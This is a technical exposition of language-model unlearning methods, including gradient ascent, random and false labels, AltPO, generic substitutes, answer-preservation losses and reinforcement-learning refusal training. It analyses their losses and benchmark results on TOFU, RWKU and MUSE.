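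Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, point out that a language model has vastly more possible outputs than a classifier, which makes it harder to define successful forgetting. Any wrong label from a classifier's fixed list is still a valid label, but a wrong sentence may be ungrammatical, answer a different question, or turn out to be true. Training loss is also a poor measure of whether a language model has forgotten, although they note that in classifiers the loss on the forgotten examples is often a strong sign of whether unlearning has worked. When they used gradient ascent to make a small model, OPT-1.3B, forget harmful replies, the loss on those replies had passed 60 after about 200 batches, but the model was still producing harmful text. It stopped only after about 1,000 batches.

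### What the choice of labels teaches

A multiple-choice question falls between the two cases, because it is written in ordinary language but has a fixed list of answers. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use questions such as when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain, with the options 1975 (correct), 1978, 1971 and 1973. The simplest method is to pick an option at random and train the model to choose it, and its effect depends on whether the correct answer is among the options that can be picked.

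Let $S$ be the set of options from which the developer draws, each with equal chance, and let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives to option $k$. Over many draws, the average loss is

$$-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k \in S}\log p_k \;=\; \log |S| + \text{KL}(U_S \parallel p)$$

where $U_S$ is the even distribution over $S$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The loss is therefore lowest when the model gives each option in $S$ a probability of $1/|S|$ and gives nothing to the options outside it. Drawing from all four years trains the model towards 25% for each. Drawing only from the three wrong years trains it towards 33% for each of them and zero for 1975.

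In the first case the model answers like one that was never trained on the event, but in the second it has learned which option to avoid. Anyone who can see the probabilities can then identify the right answer as the least likely option. Someone who sees only the replies could ask the question many times and note which year never comes up. On a test that records the model's top choice, the model in the second case would score close to 0%, while random guessing would score 25%. A score well below chance is therefore a sign that the model can still identify the right answers.

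The calculation assumes that the developer draws a new label on each pass, or trains on all the labels together as Li and Ghosh did. If the developer draws one label for each question and reuses it on every pass, a large model can memorise that label. When the label is drawn from all four options, the developer trains the model on the true answer to about a quarter of the questions. The model's overall accuracy would be the same as guessing, and an observer couldn't tell which answers were true, but a company that has promised not to disclose a client's records could hardly accept this.

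Deeb and Roger define removal in a way that makes these leaks measurable. Information about a question has been removed if a different true answer would not have predictably changed the weights after unlearning. Formally, the mutual information between the weights and the answer is zero. With four equally likely options, an observer who knows nothing about the answer lacks 2 bits of information. The table applies this idea to the model's output, assuming that training reaches its minimum loss and that the observer knows how the developer chose the labels.

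| Labels used in training | Probabilities after training | What the observer learns | Information leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| New draws from all four options | 25% each | Nothing | 0 bits |
| One draw from all four, kept | Nearly 100% on one option, which is right a quarter of the time | Nothing | 0 bits |
| One draw from the three wrong options, kept | Nearly 100% on a wrong option | One option is false | 0.42 bits |
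| New draws from the three wrong options | 33% on each wrong option | The true answer | 2 bits |

Training a model to give one fixed wrong answer reveals much less about the correct answer than training it to give every wrong answer, which identifies the correct one by elimination. With only two options there is no difference, since ruling out one reveals the other. Even when the model's output reveals nothing about the correct answer, its weights may still store that answer in a form this question doesn't elicit.

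Real training may also stop well short of the minimum loss. Graves and colleagues, like Li and Ghosh, leave the true class out of the labels, which would make the forgotten class easy to find if training reached that minimum. But Li and Ghosh's classifier still predicted the true class for nearly all the deleted digits, so their training had barely started to move it away from that class.

A model that lacks a fact also won't always assign equal probability to every possible answer. It can still use general knowledge to rule out some dates for an event it has no information about, and a model with no information about Ilse Varnholt would give a higher probability to her mother being a teacher than a lighthouse keeper. Deeb and Roger limit their definition to facts that are practically impossible to guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949.

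### Mismatched replies and false statements

Without a list of options, the cheapest wrong answer is one that belongs to some other question. Yao and colleagues took a pool of replies from an ordinary dataset and trained the model to give them in response to the prompts it was meant to forget. Written with the loss $\ell$ from earlier (they add up the token losses instead of averaging them), the term is

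$$L_{\text{mismatch}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\ell(q, r;\theta)\right]$$

Here $q$ is a prompt from the forget set and $R$ is the pool of unrelated replies. A question about Varnholt's mother might be paired with a remark about the population of China. The method pairs every prompt with the whole pool, so the result for multiple-choice labels also applies here. With the sum that Yao and colleagues use, the loss is lowest when the model gives every reply in the pool equal probability, whatever the question.

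Such replies would puzzle users, so the method suits a developer who needs to stop certain outputs and doesn't mind what replaces them. Yao and colleagues take this position. They think no answer is better than a false one, and they use mismatched replies only to supplement gradient ascent. A third loss term keeps the model's predictions on ordinary prompts close to the original model's. They say the mismatched replies stabilise training, help the model to forget and preserve its ability to write coherent sentences.

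Their results partly support this. In the test on harmful replies, OPT-1.3B originally gave harmful answers to 47% of the prompts used in training. Gradient ascent reduced this to 1%, and gradient ascent with mismatched replies reduced it to 6%. Adding the mismatched replies raised the automated quality score on ordinary questions from −3.84 to −2.98 (higher is better), and also raised it for two larger models. But when the same three models were trained to forget the first Harry Potter novel, adding the mismatched replies slightly lowered the score for all of them. When asked to continue passages from the novel, the models mostly repeated a single character, with or without the mismatched replies. Gradient ascent evidently influenced what the models wrote more than the replies did. Yao and colleagues did not test mismatched replies without gradient ascent.

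Deeb and Roger's method, Random Incorrect Answer, uses false statements that stay on the subject. It starts from a multiple-choice question and writes out each wrong option as a sentence. They had GPT-4o turn their questions into plain statements, for example "In 1975, Juan Carlos I assumed the role of King of Spain." The false versions would date the accession to 1978, 1971 and 1973. They then train the model on these sentences in the ordinary way, with a retain loss alongside. The training text includes every wrong option, so the answers aren't chosen at random, despite the method's name.

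The labels for the year are therefore spread evenly over the three wrong years, and the loss is lowest when the model gives 1975 no probability at all. Someone who has the original four options could identify the missing one, but this would be harder without them, because 1972 and 1974 would be just as improbable after complete training. Free-text answers therefore reveal less than multiple-choice answers would, provided the options stay private.

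Deeb and Roger tested three methods on Llama 3 8B, setting the strength of each so that accuracy on the knowledge to be kept fell by at most 5%. Random Incorrect Answer lowered accuracy on the forget questions less than either RMU or gradient ascent with a retain loss. To test whether the ordinary words in each sentence were weakening the training, they also computed the loss on the year alone, but this made no significant difference. For all three methods, later retraining on some of the forgotten facts brought back most of the others when the model had learned them in its original training.

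The effect may have been weak because, as in refusal training, nothing in the loss acts directly on the true answer. This explanation is more likely than the change of format from statements in training to multiple-choice questions in testing, because the other two methods were tested with the same change.

### Generic substitutes for tell-tale words

A novel is harder to unlearn than a list of dates, because most of its words have nothing to do with the knowledge to be forgotten. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) give the example of a character who says "my name is Harry". Gradient ascent on this sentence would damage the model's understanding of the phrase "my name is" and do little to remove its knowledge of the books. They wanted to replace each token with one that a model unfamiliar with Harry Potter might have predicted at that point, which they called the generic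 prediction. They found it in two ways.

The first uses a second model. They trained a copy of Llama-2-7B further on the books, which made it even more inclined to continue any text with characters and places from Hogwarts. Tokens whose scores rise in this reinforced model are probably specific to the books, so the method subtracts the rise:

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{original}} - \alpha\,\max(0,\; v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{original}})$$

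Each $v$ is the list of raw scores that a model gives to the possible next tokens, and Eldan and Russinovich set $\alpha$ to 5. After the text "Harry Potter went back to class where he saw", the original model might score "Ron" at 6.0, "Hermione" at 5.5 and "his" at 4.0. If the reinforced model scores them at 7.0, 6.2 and 3.5, the generic scores are 1.0, 2.0 and 4.0. The token with the highest generic score becomes the training label, so the model learns to continue with "his".

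The subtraction fails in two situations. The reinforced model may raise the score for "Hermione" and lower the score for "Ron" because it predicts the plot better, so "Ron" still has the top score after the subtraction. When a sentence has already named a main character, the original model may score the next name so high that extra training hardly changes the score.

The second technique deals with these cases by changing the text. Eldan and Russinovich gave GPT-4 passages from the books and asked it to list distinctive expressions with a generic substitute for each. The resulting dictionary has about 1,500 entries; for example, Hogwarts becomes "Mystic Academy", Quidditch becomes "Skyball", and Harry becomes "Jon". They swapped the terms in each block of text and recorded what the original model predicted next. They then combined these predictions with the subtraction above and used the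 result as labels for the original, unswapped text. This trains the model to continue a passage about Harry at Hogwarts as if it were about Jon at the Mystic Academy. Renaming Harry inside the model would not have been enough, because the knowledge lies in the links between Harry, Hogwarts and magic.

The swap can make a text contradict itself. If a sentence begins with "Harry" and ends with him saying "Hi, my name is Harry", the label for the last word becomes "Jon", although the model still reads "Harry" at the start. Eldan and Russinovich found that such labels made the model write inconsistent text. They fixed this by leaving a distinctive term out of the loss after its first appearance in a block, and by lowering the scores of substitutes for terms that had already appeared.

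After 120 training steps, the model's familiarity with the books, scored by GPT-4 on 300 prompts, fell from 0.290 to 0.007. The probability of "magic" after "Harry Potter studies" fell from 0.22 to zero at four decimal places, and the probability of "the" rose from 0.09 to 0.57. Scores on general benchmarks dropped slightly, for example from 0.577 to 0.557 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages. Used alone, the subtraction failed on basic prompts, such as one asking for the names of Harry's best friends, and the dictionary could match the forgetting only with more damage to the benchmark scores.

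Although the labels are meant to imitate ignorance, the model's replies are often false. When asked who Harry Potter is, it called him a British actor, writer and director, and it said his two best friends were a talking cat and a dragon. Some knowledge remained, since the model still listed Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools. Eldan and Russinovich tested the model mainly with prompts and warn that other tests might reveal more. They also doubt that the training method would work as well on textbooks and other non-fiction, which contain fewer distinctive names. It might also work less well on a biography of an ordinary person, because the words for a town or an occupation are already generic.

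### False answers written by a model

AltPO (alternate preference optimisation) uses a language model to write the false answers and adds a loss term that makes the true answer less likely. Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024), in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, designed it for question-and-answer data such as TOFU.

Mekala and colleagues give the model a question from the forget set with its true answer, and ask for a plausible alternative that changes the facts. If the question is about Varnholt's mother, the model might reply that she kept a bakery. They collect five alternatives for each question, sampling with enough randomness that the answers differ. A model that follows instructions badly may include part of the true answer in its alternatives, so they also tried taking the false answers from a base version of Llama 2 that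 had not been trained on TOFU. This worked about as well.

Each false answer $\tilde a$ then forms a pair with the true answer $a$. The training uses the DPO loss, with the false answer as the preferred one, and adds the ordinary loss on a retain-set example $(q_r, a_r)$ with weight $w$:

$$L_{\text{AltPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde a}\,[L_{\text{DPO}}(\tilde a, a \mid q)] + w\,\ell(q_r, a_r;\theta)$$

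The paired loss compares the summed token log-probabilities of the two answers, so the terms for any opening words they share cancel. If the answers are "She kept a lighthouse" and "She kept a bakery", training acts only on the choice between "lighthouse" and "bakery". A false answer that copies the wording of the true one therefore directs the training at the fact itself. Answers that differ earlier, such as "She worked as a pharmacist", lose some of this advantage, and a refusal can't focus the training this way because it differs at the first token.

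Mekala and colleagues trained on five false answers per question for two passes over the data, which takes as much compute as ten passes with one answer. They compared AltPO with other methods on TOFU's 10% task, using Llama 2 7B. In the table, forget quality is the p-value of a test of whether the unlearned model and the retain model differ in how strongly they favour true answers over false ones. A value above 0.05 counts as success. Plausibility is the share of forget-set replies that GPT-4o mini judged sensible and consistent with the question.

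| Model | Forget quality | Plausibility of forget-set replies | General usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 2.2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Retain model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| NPO | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| DPO with refusals | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.62 |

The methods differ most clearly in how plausible their replies are. NPO passes the forgetting test, but only a fifth of its replies make sense. DPO with refusals does better, but about a third of its replies are still incoherent or inconsistent with the question. The judge doesn't seem to penalise refusals as such, because on the 1% task DPO with refusals scored a perfect 1.00 for plausibility, while AltPO scored 0.83. When AltPO fails, it tends to make small changes to the names in the question. On the 5% task, AltPO scored 0.83 for plausibility and DPO with refusals scored 0.66, close to their scores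 on the 10% task.

The gap in forget quality, 0.74 against 0.37, is weak evidence that AltPO makes a model forget better than refusals do. Both models pass the test, and a p-value above the threshold doesn't measure how close two models are. In the textbook case, where two samples come from the same distribution, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

Comparing AltPO with simpler versions of itself gives much stronger evidence about the loss. When Mekala and colleagues trained the model on the same false answers with the ordinary loss, without training against the true ones, forget quality was 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵, almost as bad as before unlearning. Adding gradient ascent on the true answers raised it to 0.14, but plausibility fell from 0.87 to 0.49. Only the paired loss gave high scores on both. The poor forget quality from training on false answers alone agrees with the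 weak effect of Random Incorrect Answer, which does the same. A developer who only relabels the data and fine-tunes in the usual way should expect a model that gives fluent wrong answers but still favours the true ones much as it did before.

The number of false answers per question also matters. A model trained on only one can memorize it and repeat it confidently. If training uses five equally often, the label calculation gives each a probability of about 20% at the point where the answers diverge. Mekala and colleagues varied the number on the 10% task and recorded the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own replies.

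| False answers per question | Forget quality | Confidence in its own replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

Confidence falls steadily as the number of answers grows, as the calculation predicts. Forget quality rises to 0.74 at five answers, then falls to 0.25 at ten. Mekala and colleagues call ten an extreme case and note that 0.25 still passes. The fall may just be ordinary variation in the p-value. It may also be due to shorter training, since using ten answers per question with the same total amount of training would allow only one pass over the data.

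Mekala and colleagues want low confidence because a developer could then filter out uncertain replies before they mislead anyone. But the retain model, which never saw the data, has a confidence of 0.89 in its own invented answers, so lowering confidence by training on more false answers makes the result less like the retain model. A company worried about misinformation would want uncertain replies that it can filter, while a developer handling a deletion request might prefer replies indistinguishable from the retain model's.

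AltPO may also leave the kind of trace that appeared with multiple-choice labels. The paired loss lowers the probability of "lighthouse" in particular, but not that of most unused occupations. An observer with a short list of candidates might notice that one had become unusually improbable. Mekala and colleagues did not test for this and tried the method only on TOFU.

### Whole false passages

A developer can also replace a whole text, as Jin and colleagues did with invented biographies in RWKU. A biography covers many facts and needs no list of questions. It has to be consistent, both internally and with other passages about the same person, because contradictions may affect how the model handles other subjects.

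The paired loss is less precise on passages than on short answers. Two biographies usually diverge in the first sentence, and after that no terms in the loss cancel. Training may make the true birthplace less probable only in a text that has already given the true name, date and occupation, whereas a user is more likely to ask about the birthplace directly. The model can also reduce the loss at many points in a passage, so a low overall loss doesn't show that any particular fact has become improbable. A developer who trains on passages should therefore check the important facts one by one, with questions that the passages don't contain.

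### How random labels can leave the old knowledge in place

A theoretical result suggests how random labels can make a model look ignorant without removing what it learned. In *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (November 2026), Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich studied a very small network that sorts examples into two classes. Each example carries two signals, the first of which, called a shortcut, always agrees with the correct class. The second depends on whether two numbers have the same sign. It agrees with the correct class in the examples to be kept but indicates the wrong class in those to be forgotten.

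They scaled the numbers so that the second signal cancels out over the full data, and a network trained on all of it learns to rely only on the shortcut. The second signal becomes useful once the examples to be forgotten are removed. A network retrained on the remaining data learns that signal, and the shortcut eventually becomes negligible by comparison. Unlearning would therefore have to teach the original network the second signal to match the retrained one.

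Random relabelling doesn't achieve this. Dolgova and colleagues draw each label with equal probability from both classes, including the true one, so training pushes the network towards a 50–50 prediction on the forgotten examples and stops when it gets there. The network starts out predicting confidently from the shortcut. The proof shows that training weakens the shortcut only partly and builds up the second signal until the two cancel, although erasing the shortcut completely would also produce a 50–50 prediction.

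If the shortcut contributes an amount $m$ to the prediction, the second signal must contribute $-m$ on the forgotten examples. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of the data to be forgotten. On the examples to be kept, the scaling makes the second signal's contribution smaller, only $m\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. When $\varepsilon$ is 5%, this is a nineteenth of the shortcut's contribution. Dolgova and colleagues measure the strength of each signal, $\lambda$, by how much it varies across the full data, and find that

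$$\frac{\lambda_{\text{shortcut}}}{\lambda_{\text{second}}} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{1-\varepsilon}{2\varepsilon}$$

The ratio is 9.5 when the developer deletes 5% of the data and 49.5 when the developer deletes 1%. Fine-tuning on the kept examples at the same time leads to the same limit, whereas retraining would bring the ratio to zero. The relabelled network therefore appears to favor no label on the forgotten examples, though it still depends mainly on the signal it used before.

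Dolgova and colleagues also compared eight unlearning methods on image classifiers. They removed a fifth of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and tested how well each classifier's internal features worked for a new task, identifying flowers. The retrained classifier reached 90.3% and the original 89.7%. Random relabelling came last of the eight at 75.5%, and its classifier lacked more of the retrained classifier's features than any other method's did. AMUN reached 78.0%.

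None of these experiments used a language model, and the theorem doesn't transfer directly. It describes a network with five parameters, trained for an unlimited time on data designed to make two signals cancel, whereas fine-tuning a language model often takes a few hundred steps or fewer. The labels also differ. Random Incorrect Answer and AltPO leave out the true answer, so their training continues to lower its probability even after the model is undecided. Cancellation is still a plausible explanation of how a language model could give wrong answers while keeping the right ones in its weights, and it would fit the retraining results for Random Incorrect Answer. To test it, researchers would need to examine the internals of a model trained on wrong answers and check whether the signal for the true answer had shrunk or was still there but cancelled by an opposing one.

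## Refusing every form of the targeted question and no others

A model trained to refuse questions about the novelist Ilse Varnholt may also start refusing questions about other novelists, which is called over-refusal. Or it may refuse the questions it saw in training but answer when a user words them differently. A single short round of training can produce both errors. In *RULE*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse a small number of questions about people from RWKU, and scored its replies by their overlap with the true answers. The score on plain questions about the targets fell from 70.3 to 43.0, but on fill-in-the-blank sentences it fell only from 85.6 to 77.1. The score on neighbouring content, which should have stayed the same, fell from 87.6 to 77.4.

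One way to cover more wordings of a question is to include them in the training data. Singh and colleagues compared ten passes over data with five rephrasings of every question against sixty passes over the original questions alone, which takes about the same amount of training. The JensUn method made the model forget all the targeted facts in both cases. Accuracy on neighbouring events, which the model was supposed to remember, was somewhat better with the rephrasings, at 56.0% against 50.4%.

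### Why refusals spread

Over-refusal is puzzling because most recipes for refusal training already include retain-set examples with their true answers. Yuan and colleagues studied it on TOFU's 5% task, combining plain refusal training with the ordinary retain loss. On a scale from 0 to 1, the wording of the model's replies about the forgotten authors overlapped with the true answers by about 0.01. The overlap was no higher for the invented authors it was supposed to remember (0.01), real authors (0.01), or general facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower (0.00). Yet the true answers about the authors it was supposed to remember still had an average token probability of 0.74.

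Their explanation is that the two sets of questions are similar, so training that makes a refusal more likely after a question about Varnholt also makes it more likely after a question about another novelist. The retain loss keeps the true answer likely, but it has no term that penalizes refusals.

The ordinary retain loss discourages over-refusal, because a model can't be nearly certain of both the true answer and a refusal, but it does so only weakly. The loss averages over all the tokens of the answer, while the model decides whether to refuse at the first, so the effect is weaker for longer answers. Take a 20-token answer about another novelist's mother in which every token has a probability of 0.95. The retain loss is 0.05. If refusal training cuts the probability of the first token to 0.02, the model will almost always refuse, but the loss rises only to 0.24. The loss would rise just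 as much if the probability of every token fell to 0.78, and the model would then still usually give the right answer.

### The answer-preservation loss

Yuan and colleagues replaced the ordinary retain loss with one that compares the true answer and a refusal directly. For each retain-set question $q$ with true answer $a$, they draw a refusal $a_{\text{IDK}}$ from TOFU's pool of templates and compute the answer-preservation loss:

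$$L_{\text{AP}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(a_{\text{IDK}}\mid q)}{p_\theta(a\mid q)}\right)\right]$$

With $\sigma$ written out, the loss for a single example is:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(a_{\text{IDK}}\mid q)}{p_\theta(a\mid q)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

It shrinks towards zero as the true answer becomes more likely than the refusal. Differentiating it with the chain rule gives

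$$W\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a_{\text{IDK}}\mid q) - \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a\mid q)\big), \qquad W = \frac{1}{1+\left(\dfrac{p_\theta(a\mid q)}{p_\theta(a_{\text{IDK}}\mid q)}\right)^{\beta}}$$

Training moves the weights against this gradient, so the first term lowers the probability of the refusal and the second raises the probability of the true answer. The ordinary retain loss never lowers the refusal's probability directly. The factor $W$ scales both terms.

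Yuan and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.1. If the true answer starts out $e^{20}$ (about 485 million) times as likely as the refusal, the ratio raised to the power 0.1 is $e^{2}$, or 7.39, so $W$ is 1/8.39, about 0.12. Such a ratio is plausible for whole sentences, since ten tokens with a probability of 0.135 each have a joint probability of about $e^{-20}$. $W$ rises to 0.5 if refusals spread until the two are equally likely, and to 0.88 if the refusal becomes $e^{20}$ times as likely as the answer. The resistance is mild while the model answers normally and grows as refusals become more likely. A larger $\beta$ would delay this growth. With $\beta$ at 1, the starting weight would be about two billionths, and the loss would have almost no effect until the refusal was nearly as likely as the answer.

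The formula looks like the DPO loss but has no reference model, so the developer doesn't need to keep a copy of the original model. It uses the probability of the whole answer rather than an average per token, so a collapse in the first token's probability counts in full, however long the answer is.

Like DPO, however, it depends only on a ratio, so the loss can stay low while the true answer and the refusal both become less likely and some third reply, such as a plausible but wrong answer, becomes more likely. A developer who uses it should check that replies to neighbouring questions are correct, not just that they aren't refusals.

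### The test on real people

The main test used the 20 real people from the comparison of plain refusal training with DPO. Yuan and colleagues used another 20 people as the retain set and measured usefulness on 20 more who were in neither set. The forgetting score was 0.82 with either retain loss, but the two losses had very different effects on the model's answers about the other people.

| Measure on the 20 people held out for testing | Before training | Refusals with ordinary retain loss | Refusals with answer-preservation loss |
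|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the true answer | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| Average token probability of the true answer | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Preference for true over false answers | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Variety of words in the reply | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Similarity in meaning to the original model's reply | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Share of replies that imply the true answer | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
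| Usefulness (harmonic mean of the six) | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.53 |

The zero in the last row comes from the harmonic mean, the number of measures divided by the sum of their reciprocals, which is zero if any measure is zero. With a plain average, the three columns would score 0.70, 0.31 and 0.61. The 0.31 would be misleading because much of it comes from the perfect score for variety, which a short refusal gets by repeating no words. The model was refusing nearly every question about people it should have remembered. But the average probability of the true answers had gone up slightly, so a developer who watched only that number during training would have missed the problem.

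The answer-preservation loss prevents most of this damage, but some remains. In the row for correct replies, the share of replies that imply the true answer fell from 63% to 44%, so the model lost about three in ten of its correct answers about these people. The refusals may not account for the whole drop. In separate runs that trained only LoRA's added weights, ordinary training on the retain set alone lowered usefulness from 0.61 to 0.48.

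The model also did worse on more distant knowledge. Its accuracy on the TriviaQA quiz fell from 0.51 to 0.34 with the answer-preservation loss and to 0.25 with the ordinary retain loss. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the quiz is vulnerable because its short questions and answers look like the forget set. LoRA prevented most of this drop. With LoRA and the answer-preservation loss, the model scored 0.47 on TriviaQA and 0.53 on the held-out people, and forgot as much as before. With LoRA and the ordinary retain loss, it scored 0.46 on TriviaQA but still zero on the held-out people. Limiting which weights can change seems to have protected general knowledge, but protecting closely related knowledge required a loss that counteracts the refusal.

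On TOFU, the new loss kept usefulness between 0.75 and 0.76 on all three tasks. The ordinary retain loss gave 0.67 on the 1% task, 0.00 on the 5% task and 0.06 on the 10% task, so a developer who tested only the smallest task could easily miss the problem. Forgetting was slightly weaker with the new loss, for example 0.75 instead of 0.80 on the 5% task. Much of the targeted knowledge probably remained in the weights. When combined with DPO, the new loss also preserved usefulness, but it lowered the forgetting score on the 5% task from 0.82 to 0.55.

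### Repeated deletion requests

Deletion requests arrive over months or years, and each new round of training starts from a model that earlier rounds have changed. Yuan and colleagues imitated this by making a model forget TOFU in successive portions. After each portion, they used all the authors not yet forgotten as the retain set.

When the portions were 1% of the data, refusal training with the answer-preservation loss kept the model useful throughout. Refusal training with the ordinary retain loss also avoided collapse. With gradient ascent, NPO and DPO, usefulness fell nearly to zero at some point. Yuan and colleagues traced NPO's failure to its reference model, which in each round was the altered model from the previous round. Using the original model as the reference every time stabilised training, but the developer then had to keep a model that still contained the deleted data.

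The answer-preservation loss failed later, when the portions were 10%. Usefulness declined over the last few rounds and was close to zero after nine, when 90% of the authors had been unlearned. The model still answered accurately on the retain set, but it had lost its ability to answer questions about real authors and general facts, which the retain set did not include. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a shrinking retain set is easier to master. The true answers then become far more likely than the refusals, $W$ becomes small, and the loss stops counteracting refusals even though they are spreading outside the retain set.

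As a remedy based on this explanation, they topped up the retain set with examples from Alpaca, an unrelated collection of instructions and replies, whenever it fell below 2,000 examples. This prevented much of the late decline, but it is a partial solution because they leave open how best to choose the extra examples when the forget set is much larger than the retain set. Few developers will ever delete 90% of a dataset, but the failure has a more general cause. If the retain set contains only close neighbours of the forget set, the model can still do well on it while forgetting how to answer everything else, so it makes sense to include some unrelated questions from the start.

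### Rewarding refusals only where they belong

The methods described so far train on fixed texts. Reinforcement learning instead has the model write its own replies, scores them, and makes the better ones more likely. Zhang, Jin and colleagues apply this to unlearning in their method RULE, which has two stages.

The first stage is ordinary refusal training on a small forget set. It is needed because the original model almost never refuses questions about a famous person, and reinforcement learning can reward refusals only if some appear among the model's sampled replies.

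For the second stage, they add *boundary questions*, which are close to the forget questions but should still get an answer. A language model writes them by replacing the target's name with another and keeping the rest of the question, so that a question about Stephen King becomes one about J.K. Rowling. The model being trained then writes several replies to each question, and a simple rule gives each reply a reward:

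$$\text{forget question: } \tfrac{1}{2}[\text{refuses}] + \tfrac{1}{2}[\text{names the target}]$$

$$\text{boundary question: } \tfrac{1}{2}[\text{does not refuse}] + \tfrac{1}{2}[\text{overlaps enough with the original answer}]$$

Each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The rule detects refusals by matching responses against a list of patterns. The "original answer" is the one the model gave before any unlearning, so training preserves its earlier mistakes along with its knowledge. To see what the rule encourages, suppose the original model says that the mother of a second invented novelist, Marta Quill, was a nurse.

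| Question about the mother of | Reply | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ilse Varnholt | "I can't help with questions about Ilse Varnholt." | 1 |
| Ilse Varnholt | "I don't know." | 0.5 |
| Ilse Varnholt | "Ilse Varnholt's mother kept a lighthouse." | 0.5 |
| Marta Quill | "Her mother was a nurse." | 1 |
| Marta Quill | "I don't know." | 0 |

In the third row, a reply that gives away the secret scores as high as a bare refusal if it includes Varnholt's name. The right reply still scores highest, but the rule doesn't distinguish the worst outcome from an acceptable one. Word overlap is also a crude test of correctness. "Her mother was a teacher" shares four of its five words with the original answer and could get full marks.

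In one version of the method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), training compares the replies to a question with one another. If four replies receive rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, training makes the first more likely and the last less likely. If all four receive the same reward, the model learns nothing from comparing them. A penalty also discourages large changes from the model produced by the first stage.

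The table shows how much Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers on RWKU overlap with the true answers. Lower scores are better in the first three columns, and higher scores are better in the last.

| Model | Fill-in-the-blank sentences | Plain questions | Adversarial prompts | Neighbouring content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.6 | 70.3 | 74.7 | 87.6 |
| After the first stage (refusal training only) | 77.1 | 43.0 | 51.2 | 77.4 |
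| After both stages (GRPO) | 28.0 | 16.8 | 38.3 | 73.7 |

After the second stage, the model answered far fewer of the rephrased questions it should have refused. Its score on fill-in-the-blank sentences fell by 49 points, even though the training used questions. This is the second stage's clearest advantage over fixed-text refusal training, which in the original RWKU experiments did about as well on plain questions but left the fill-in-the-blank score at 72.7. A model that learns from its own varied replies may learn to avoid the person as a topic, and not just to open with a refusal when asked a question.

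RULE made refusals much broader but slightly worsened the damage to neighbouring content, where the score fell from 77.4 to 73.7. NPO with a retain term scored 77.6 on neighbouring content but left much more of the target knowledge accessible, with a score of 40.6 on plain questions.

Without the boundary questions, the model would have done far worse on neighbouring content. When Zhang, Jin and colleagues replaced them with questions from another target's forget set, the score on that content fell to 23.6, while the overall score on the target fell only from 27.7 to 19.9. The replacements were also about someone the model was supposed to remember, so including just any questions it should answer isn't enough. The close match in wording seems to matter, because it leaves the name as the only clue to whether the model should refuse.

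Skipping the first stage had the opposite effect. The overall score on the target fell only from 76.9 to 71.4, because the model rarely produced refusals that training could reward. Prompting the model to forget the target while it wrote its replies helped only partly, with scores of 44.2 on the target and 65.5 on neighbouring content.

### Replaying the hardest questions

Some questions stay difficult throughout this training. In *Replay What Matters*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that RULE soon handled many questions correctly but kept sampling replies to them, even though replies that all earn the same reward provide nothing to learn from. RULE also discarded replies to difficult questions after using them once.

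Their method, ReRULE, saves a group of replies when its average reward falls below a threshold, usually 0.4. Later in training, each step combines new replies with some of the saved ones. An earlier version of the model wrote the saved replies, so the method weights each one by how likely the current model is to write it, relative to the earlier version:

$$\rho = \frac{p_{\text{now}}(\text{reply}\mid q)}{p_{\text{then}}(\text{reply}\mid q)}$$

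It limits very large and very small weights so that no single reply dominates. Replay can't help with difficult questions for which every reply in the group earned zero, because reusing those replies adds no information. The useful groups contain mostly failures and an occasional better reply, which training can reinforce more than once.

The largest improvement came on MUSE-Books, a benchmark in which Llama-2-7B must forget the text of the Harry Potter novels. RULE and ReRULE forgot equally well, lowering the score for knowledge of the books from 63.9 to 1.4. But the score for knowledge the model should keep was 56.2 with replay and 46.3 without it, compared with 55.2 in the original model. When Pang and colleagues saved groups at random instead of choosing the hard ones, the score fell back to 46.3. This is good evidence that the choice of questions, not the additional training, made the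 difference.

The hard cases suggest why the model struggles. It should refuse to say how long Snape has taught at Hogwarts, but it should name the dragon that Hagrid kept illegally. Both questions are about the same novels, so the model can't use the name or the subject to decide which one to refuse. In a real deployment, a boundary this arbitrary would be a reason to reconsider the request before looking for a better training method.

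Replay helped less where the boundary was clearer. On RWKU, it lowered the overall score on the target from 27.7 to 24.2 and barely changed the score on neighbouring content, which went from 73.7 to 74.1. An automated judge rated the refusals less helpful with replay (56.3) than without it (71.9). On TOFU's 1% task, replay didn't improve forgetting, and general usefulness was slightly lower.

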